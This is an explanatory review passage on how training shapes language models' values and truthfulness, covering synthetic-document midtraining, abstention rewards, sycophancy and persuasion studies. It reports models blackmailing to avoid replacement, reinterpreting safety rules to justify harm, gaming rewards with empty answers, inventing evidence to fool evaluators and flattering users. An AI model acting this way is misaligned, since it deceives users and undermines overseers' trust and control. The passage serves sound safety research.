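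The gain also persisted through reinforcement learning. The team trained several versions of a model in the small Haiku class with rewards for harmless behaviour, and those first trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage. This is encouraging for a developer whose rewards favour the same behaviour as its documents. It provides little evidence about what happens when rewards favour something else, and the team doesn't claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded cheating.

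### Why documents can teach more than chats

Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats by turning each document about the constitution into a conversation in which a user asks about Claude's values and the reply contains the same information as the document. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and did better on a test for hallucinations. Their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour than on knowledge.

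Anthropic's team thinks documents teach facts better than example conversations because a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining, so it already uses such text as a source of information. Example conversations mainly teach it how to use what it knows. A reply containing facts new to the model could teach it that those facts are true, but could also teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about that subject. Gekhman and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on new facts increased hallucination. Still, Anthropic's team says it doesn't fully understand the advantage of documents, and Slocum and colleagues could plant false claims with conversations about as well as with documents.

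Brazilek and Tidmarsh found a much larger advantage for documents when they taught compassion for animals to an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it on 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and research ethics, and another model graded the answers. The model trained on documents scored 77%, compared with 40% for one trained on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs. But the documents were much longer, and the model learned from every token in them, while the other model learned only from the answers. The model trained on documents therefore learned from 27 times as many tokens (5.12 million against 0.19 million), so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from the format.

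Documents stating that AI assistants naturally care about animals worked better than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI, as the persona account predicts. The documents never mentioned humans, yet they also made the model more compassionate towards humans than a control model trained on documents about urban density.

This advantage shrank to 48% against 42% after 2,500 samples of unrelated fine-tuning and disappeared after 5,000. By contrast, the models of Tice and colleagues kept roughly the same misalignment rates through 728 million tokens of further training on quizzes and programming. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training matters, because they added their documents after post-training.

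A model can also learn to name values without reliably acting on them. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes how an interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about the traits they wanted it to have. The documents taught the model to name those traits much better than example conversations did, but early versions that could name them didn't reliably show them in conversation. After weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities, the team got documents to improve behaviour on most of its safety tests.

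Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less. This could mean they had learned its content as well as its wording. But the models also trained on different numbers of document tokens, which could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

A different weakness of conversations is that they can teach a model habits nobody intended. The team at Google DeepMind wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". Documents can describe good behaviour while passing on fewer habits of format, though the team had to remove repetitive plots from its documents too.

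### When examples fit more than one value

Documents can also affect which value a model learns from a set of examples, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two versions of a model spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave. Both versions included the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things. They trained a separate copy of the same Llama base model on documents about each version, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

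The models generalized differently from the same conversations. The one trained on the affordability documents favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect, so both kinds of training contributed.

The method also worked in a more realistic test, in which an AI handling a company's email learns that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by doing harm. Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explained why fear of replacement can distort judgement, and trained two open models on documents about the spec before fine-tuning them on simple conversations. The misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning about the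 spec, left the rates at 48% and 14%. But with much more fine-tuning of this kind, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. The rates with and without them were then both close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference.

The models' behavior also depended on how the spec was written. With a bare list of rules, the models sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

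Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later examples can override the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew reduced this to 13%.

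The Bayesian view of training gives a rough idea of why so few examples could matter:

odds of following the charter after fine-tuning = odds before × P(examples | charter) ÷ P(examples | lowest price)

Examples that fit both motives equally well don't change the odds set by the documents. But suppose each of the 164 conflicting examples is only 10% more likely under the lowest-price motive. Together they shift the odds towards that motive by a factor of 1.1^164, or about 6 million. Real models don't update this neatly, but the calculation shows why a few examples that clearly favor one motive can outweigh a large body of documents when the other examples favor neither.

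Both versions of the model could describe the charter when asked, and they endorsed it at about the same rate, even though one of them usually ignored it when assigning crews. A developer who only asked the models about their values would have missed this difference.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The improvement was smaller still when the documents described the rules without showing an AI applying them. This is a problem for the method, whose main appeal is that it might teach behaviour that developers can't demonstrate. However, the experiments mostly used one simple invented setting and one run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones.

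### Do test answers predict conduct?

The largest effects in *Alignment Pretraining* come from a test in which a small model chooses between two options, one of them harmful. The harmful option is usually easy to recognise. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time as a harmless assistant and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI, so a low rate could mean only that a model has learned which answer an AI is supposed to give. Tice and colleagues say that more realistic tests would need long tasks and tools, which their models couldn't handle. They also note that they measured tendencies rather than the ability to carry out a harmful plan, and that they used small models and no reinforcement learning.

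The synthetic documents also closely resemble the test. The average matching question had about 2,800 documents on each side, within the range that Slocum and colleagues needed to plant a single false claim. The held-out questions are a better check, but the same model wrote them in the same format and on similar themes. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may be the main reason their documents did so much better than stories.

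Other training can produce similarly low rates of harmful choices. With the same description of the assistant in the prompt, the Allen Institute's ordinary 7-billion-parameter models, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, made harmful choices on 8% and 13% of the matching questions, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The documents clearly improved the models trained on them, but models may not need them to do well on this test.

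OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good examples, another on the same amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. It then gave all three reasoning training on mathematics and code, but no safety training.

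On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. In more realistic chats, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about misalignment may make the subject more prominent for a model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly.

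This is a serious problem for the idea that documents of this kind determine how a model acts. But the experiment used fictional scenarios and added them only in midtraining, so it doesn't test every kind of document. The results from Anthropic and from Li and colleagues are better evidence about conduct, because their models had to act in a longer scenario and could find out for themselves that they had a chance to misbehave. Those scenarios are still fictional, and both studies combined their documents with example conversations. The evidence so far supports using documents along with matching examples more than relying on documents alone.

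### The case against removing text about AI failure

If bad examples can make a model worse, developers might want to remove discussion of AI misbehaviour from the corpus. The main objection is that this would also remove much of what people have written about why an AI's actions are good or bad. A model that had never encountered the idea of cheating on a reward might cheat less often at first, but if it discovered a way to cheat, it would have less basis for recognising that its developers didn't want this. It would also be less useful to people who study AI risks or write policy about them.

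Tice and colleagues don't recommend general filtering of this kind either. Their good examples worked without it, and adding the filter lowered the post-trained model's rate only from 9% to 7%. They consider this gain too small to justify the complexity and the loss of useful text. The good examples often describe the harmful option and explain why the AI rejected it, so a model trained on them also learns about the danger. Tice and colleagues see a possible exception for specific details, such as how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

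Adding good examples might also make a more capable model trust its developers less, if it recognises the examples as artificial. This is speculation, and developers could reduce the risk by labelling the documents as synthetic. Slocum and colleagues found that similar labels did little to weaken a model's belief in plausible claims, so the labels might not make the documents much less effective.

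## Does rewarding correct answers make a model truthful?

Developers can also reward a model directly for being right. This usually produces more correct answers, but it can also produce more false ones. A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or say so. If saying so earns the same reward as a wrong answer, training favours guessing.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a model that answers a question has a probability p of being right. Its expected reward for answering is p times the reward for a correct answer, plus 1 − p times the reward for an error. Answering pays better than abstaining when

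p > (reward for abstaining − reward for error) ÷ (reward for correct answer − reward for error)

The table shows this threshold for four scoring rules.

| Correct answer | Abstention | Error | Answering pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

Under the first rule, even a wild guess is better than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues largely blamed this kind of scoring for errors that persist after pretraining. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scoring rule can favour guessing even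 if no one uses it as a training reward.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how accuracy can mislead. On a test of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini gave 20.6% correct answers and 76.8% wrong ones. GPT-5-mini gave 16.0% correct answers and 20.8% wrong ones, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, but if each error subtracts a point, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. It had been less accurate at first because it abstained more often, rather than because it knew less.

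To fix this, they propose stating the scoring rule in each question. They tested this with a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When no rule was stated, the method lowered the accuracy of all four leading models they tried, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it improved every model's score at every penalty for errors when the rule was stated. The models were also overconfident. When each error lost them 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users seldom say how serious a mistake would be.

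### Do incentives really cause hallucination?

The threshold shows which behaviour a scoring rule favours, but not how much of a model's hallucination the rule causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, but don't separate the two experimentally. The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) also treats the effect of rewards as a hypothesis. It calls for experiments that randomly assign different rewards and count errors, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions.

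Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation more completely. They argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. In their view, a transformer completes statistical patterns in text and does not represent facts as such, so it will produce falsehoods as part of its normal operation. If they are right, changing the reward should do little to reduce hallucination.

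### A separate score for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same open models on the same factual questions with two rewards, using another language model to grade the answers. The two-valued reward gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-valued reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

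The difference matters because the algorithm compares each answer with others to the same question. Suppose a group of four answers contains one abstention and three errors. Under the two-valued reward, all four score −1, so the algorithm has no basis for favoring any of them. Under the three-valued reward, the abstention scores 0, above the group's average of −0.75, so training makes abstaining more likely.

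Now suppose the group has two correct answers, one abstention and one error. The average reward is 0.25, so training makes abstaining less likely. In general, the three-valued reward favours abstention when there are more errors than correct answers and discourages it when there are fewer. This is the same 50% threshold, applied to a sample of the model's own answers.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages averaged over four tests. The model had to answer from memory, without retrieved documents.

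| Further training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Rewarding only correctness added about 5 correct answers and 10 wrong ones per 100 questions. The three-valued reward led to 5.7 fewer correct answers per 100 than this two-valued reward, and 42.8 fewer wrong ones. If an abstention counts as zero, the two-valued reward is better only when a correct answer is more than 7.5 times as good as a wrong answer is bad. Qwen2.5-7B had a larger drop in correct answers, from 28.6% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%.

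The two-valued reward can reduce errors when the prompt includes retrieved documents. In that setting, it raised Llama's accuracy from 37.7% to 52.2% and lowered its error rate from 54.1% to 47.7%. Rewarding correct answers can teach a model to find an answer in the documents it is given, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored, such as a person's birthday.

These results are strong evidence that incentives affect hallucination, at least in small models, because changing only the reward cut the error rate from 63% to 21%. They also count against the claim that false answers are inherent to transformers. The model could often identify questions it should not answer. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained on the two-valued reward was wrong on nearly all of them. Still, a fifth of its answers to the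 ordinary questions were wrong, so the incentive to guess can't be the only cause of hallucination.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25 and 75%. With documents in the prompt, the three rewards gave these results on one of the tests:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
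| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they measure truthfulness as the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which also counts abstentions as 0. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The experiment shows that developers can adjust how cautious a model is, but the right level depends on how much harm an error would do, which is greater for a drug dose than for a trivia question.

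### Collapse into abstention

The adjustment is less smooth in practice than in the formula. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical exam questions with four possible answers and "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and the reward for abstaining varied. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers; the rest were abstentions.

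| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B, correct | Granite 2B, wrong | Qwen3 4B, correct | Qwen3 4B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 60.6 | 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 60.0 | 33.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 |

A random guess between four options is right 25% of the time, so when the reward for abstaining is −0.5, abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and neither model abstained. As that reward rose, Qwen gradually abstained more often, while Granite went from abstaining on 7% of questions to 78%, and then to all of them. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but Granite's increase is too large for that.

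The threshold alone predicts total abstention only if Granite had less than a 65% chance of answering each question correctly. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the same kind of collapse to the training process. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Early on, most of the groups from which the model could learn anything about abstaining contained only abstentions and errors. In such a group, an abstention always scores above average, however small its advantage over an error.

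Training therefore keeps strengthening abstention before the model has had much practice at answering correctly. The model can then start abstaining on questions it could have answered. Once it abstains every time, all the rewards in each group are the same and learning stops. In the worst case, with the smallest batches of training questions, Llama reached 100% abstention and stayed there.

Gao and colleagues address this by making the reward depend on whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one answer in a group is correct, correct answers earn 1, while abstentions and errors both earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the first stage of training, they apply this rule to half the questions and reward only correctness on the other half, so that the model practises answering. In the second stage, they apply it to every question.

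The model must still abstain sometimes after the first stage. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only correctness throughout that stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention because there was none left to reward. Jha and colleagues found the same problem with open-ended mathematics. Granite abstained on only 0.03% of those problems before training, and reward training alone left the rate at zero.

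The table compares the methods on Natural Questions, a test built from real search queries.

| Further training | Llama 3.1 8B, correct | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong | Qwen2.5-7B, correct | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 44.5 |
| Correctness only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 63.0 |
| Fixed three-valued reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 24.2 |

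KARL recovers many of the correct answers that the fixed reward loses, but it also produces more errors than the fixed reward does, nearly five times as many for Qwen. This is probably because its rule sets a much lower confidence threshold for answering. An abstention gets a reward of 1 only if every other answer in the group is wrong. If the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer, and each is correct with probability p, the chance that all seven are wrong is (1 − p)^7. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when p > (1 − p)^7, which is true once p exceeds about 20%.

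Which method is better again depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If an error cancels out one correct answer, KARL scores 26.0 points per 100 questions for Llama, against 23.4 for the fixed reward, but 2.1 for Qwen, against 6.8. If an error subtracts three points, the fixed reward scores higher for both models. Gao and colleagues use a different reliability score, which also penalises excessive caution, and KARL ranks first on it for both models. Their method does seem to prevent the collapse, but that doesn't mean it finds the right balance.

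### Checking answers against retrieved text

Unlike short factual questions, most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, built a reward for long-form answers by checking them against web pages. They took prompts from a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models and saved as many as ten relevant pages for each. During training, another language model compared each new answer with passages from those pages. An answer earned 1 if the checker found no contradiction and 0 if it found any, so a single wrong date could reduce the reward to 0.

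"I don't know" doesn't contradict anything, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. The earlier formula therefore gives a threshold of 100%, and a model that only maximized reward would answer only when certain. The KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the starting model, prevents this. With the penalty, answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions, as in the earlier Great Wall example.

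Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, answers wrongly 15% of the time, and abstains 5% of the time. If training removes the errors and keeps the ratio of correct answers to abstentions, the model will be right 94% of the time. On a harder question, where it starts with 5% correct answers, 85% wrong answers and 10% abstentions, it will abstain 67% of the time. The same reward teaches the model to usually answer the first question and usually abstain on the second because it was more likely to be right about the first before training.

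The results roughly fit this account. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 71.2% to 26.8% after training, and it abstained on 55.2% of questions. It answered about 18% of questions correctly, down from about 20%. When Chen and colleagues told the model to guess, it was right about as often as before training (20.6% against 20.2%), so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

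When the KL penalty was too weak, the model earned the reward with very short, uninformative answers that left little to contradict. Models trained instead on a reward based on the share of claims that the pages support added true but irrelevant facts or made vague statements. One model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with this reward, but only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward.

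### Who decides what counts as correct?

All of these methods reward agreement with a grader, so they make a model truthful only to the extent that the grader is right. Mathematics and multiple-choice exams are the easiest cases, but even there the grader has to accept correct answers in unfamiliar wording. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, Llama gave almost no correct answers and abstained about 96% of the time. This was probably because the rules rejected many correct answers, so answering earned less reward on average than abstaining.

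A more flexible grader can make the opposite mistake. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as judges sometimes accept long, wrong answers, even in mathematics. Chen and colleagues found that a judge asked to rate overall quality gave more weight to detail than to accuracy. When they corrected a factual error in one answer, the answer's rating rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Training on that judge's ratings slightly increased Qwen3-8B's rate of false claims in long answers.

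When answers are checked against retrieved text, the people who wrote the pages and the search engine that selected them determine what counts as correct. If the pages repeat a popular myth, an answer that corrects it gets no reward because it contradicts them. The check also gives full reward to false claims that the pages don't mention. This method should therefore work best on well-documented subjects, and worst where sources repeat one another's errors or where nobody has written much.

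Contested questions are even harder because the threshold formula assumes that each question has a correct answer and that the grader knows it. Whether a government should raise taxes depends on values as well as facts, so an answer key would record someone's opinion. A developer could keep such questions out of the training data, but a reward model trained only on facts will still score any political statement it receives.

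In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using public datasets of scientific facts, common misconceptions and claims checked against Wikipedia. They then had the models score more than 13,000 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. The models tended to score the left-leaning statement higher. This preference was strongest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also tended to favour left-leaning statements.

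Left-leaning statements on climate may score higher partly because they more often agree with established science. That explanation is less convincing for labour unions, where many of the disagreements are about policy. Fulay and colleagues found little explicitly political material in the truthfulness datasets, which makes political opinions in the data a less likely explanation. The language model that wrote the test pairs may also have made one side sound more factual than the other.

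The lean may also come from the text the reward models learned from before their truthfulness training. All of those trained on truthfulness data came from a single family of language models, Pythia. Christian and colleagues later found that reward models keep some of the values of the language model they start from, which makes this explanation more plausible, although they didn't study truthfulness data. Training reward models from several families on the same facts would be a good test. If the lean varied with the family, the facts could not be its main source.

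It is also unclear how much such a lean would affect a finished assistant. Fulay and colleagues used their reward models to score ready-made statements, not to train a chatbot. The experiments with abstention rewards did train models, but they measured errors and general ability, not political opinions. Their graders compared each answer with a key or a set of documents, so a general preference had less opportunity to affect the score than it would with a learned reward model.

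## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for pleasing or persuading people?

When there is no answer key, developers can reward the answers people like, using raters' comparisons or users' thumbs-up clicks. These people usually can't tell whether an answer is true, so training strengthens whatever raises their rating. That may be correctness, but it may also be a confident tone, agreement with the user, or an error too subtle to notice in a few minutes.

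A model may learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. It can also learn to make wrong answers more convincing to people who had no opinion beforehand.

### How approval and accuracy come apart

The earlier formula for reward training shows how this can happen even when raters are fairly good judges. In a hypothetical example, raters approve of a correct answer 70% of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 40%, and a wrong answer with invented evidence 90%. The reward is the approval rate, and a higher β again means stronger reward training. The table shows percentages.

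| β | Correct | Ordinary wrong answer | Convincing wrong answer | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reward training) | 50.0 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 67.9 | 13.6 | 18.5 | 69.6 |
| 10 | 56.1 | 2.5 | 41.4 | 77.5 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 84.5 | 86.9 |

Light training on human approval makes the model more accurate because raters catch most ordinary errors. Heavier training keeps raising approval, but by making the model more likely to give the rare answers that fool raters. A developer who tracked only approval would see steady progress throughout.

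### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants trained with human feedback. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user responded to its answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Accuracy fell by up to 27% when users tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

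To see whether human ratings could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful answers.

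Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. To account for this, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge both the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it in three preference datasets. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

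The gap was often largest when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred answers that pushed back. These results weaken the explanation that models flatter people because raters in general like flattery. Rewarding deserved agreement could still cause problems, since a model trained on users who are mostly right may learn that agreeing is rewarded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the three datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy would result from gaps of this size.

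People may judge differently when the answer is about their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Another 1,605 people read replies about invented conflicts. Across the experiments, participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the affirming model more, and often called it "objective" or "fair".

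In the live chats, affirmation left people 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They would have rated the affirming answer higher, even though it arguably served them worse. A warm, human-like style did not significantly change the quality ratings, which suggests that people were responding to the agreement itself. However, the experiments had no neutral reply, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism.

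### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval training also makes errors more convincing. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. For the passage questions, the reward came from a reward model trained on either Chatbot Arena votes or people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the code only had to pass the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

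The researchers then paid 45 evaluators, with bonuses for accuracy, to judge answers from before and after training. The evaluators had 3 minutes for each passage question and 10 minutes for each program. Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one both counted as errors.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before (%) | Evaluators' error rate after (%) |
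|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

Actual correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the Chatbot Arena reward, evaluators accepted 70.2% of its answers after training, up from 46.7%. The trained model invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passage. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong.

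The programming result is the least surprising, because the reward was designed to copy a known weakness of the raters. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, since developers commonly use votes like these. Both models were small, though, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem with an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025 in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

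The update combined several changes that had each seemed helpful on its own, including better use of memory and more recent data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, which the model had partly learned to seek. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and launched it.

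By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation), and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process, said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even if user trials looked good, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also announced changes to training and system prompts. In a passage that the blogger Willison (2025) quoted, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

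This is strong evidence that the tests had a blind spot, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report results from removing one change at a time. The thumbs-up signal may have been the main cause or only one of several.

### Training for warmth

Training a model to sound friendlier can make it less accurate, even when the training uses no reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their meaning. They fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

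Models trained to be warm gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The original models also made more errors when a user stated a wrong belief, but warmth training made the increase larger.

To test whether fine-tuning itself caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a blunt, neutral style. Changes in those models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but a 7-point gap in error rates remained after adjusting for length. The warm models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed, except for a drop in the smallest model's knowledge score, so a developer relying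 on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

One possible explanation is that people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths when they want to be kind. A model that learned this pattern from human writing could become less likely to contradict users when it adopts a warmer tone, even if every training example is accurate. If raters favour warm answers, training a model for their approval could have the same side effect, although Cheng and colleagues found no sign that a warm style alone raised ratings.

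### Training for persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, studied persuasion on a much larger scale. In its experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. The researchers measured how far each person's opinion moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. They also had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample, its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

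They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This method selects among the chatbot's answers without retraining it, so it applies less pressure than reinforcement learning can. They also tried fine-tuning models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table compares these methods with a change OpenAI made to its own model.

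| Change | Effect on opinion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies, Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Prompts also affected accuracy. The most persuasive of the eight tested was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. With this prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the others.

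Models seem to have persuaded people mainly by making more claims. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Under the most persuasive combination of methods, a model made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or 6.6 claims, were inaccurate. The average conversation had 0.9 inaccurate claims.

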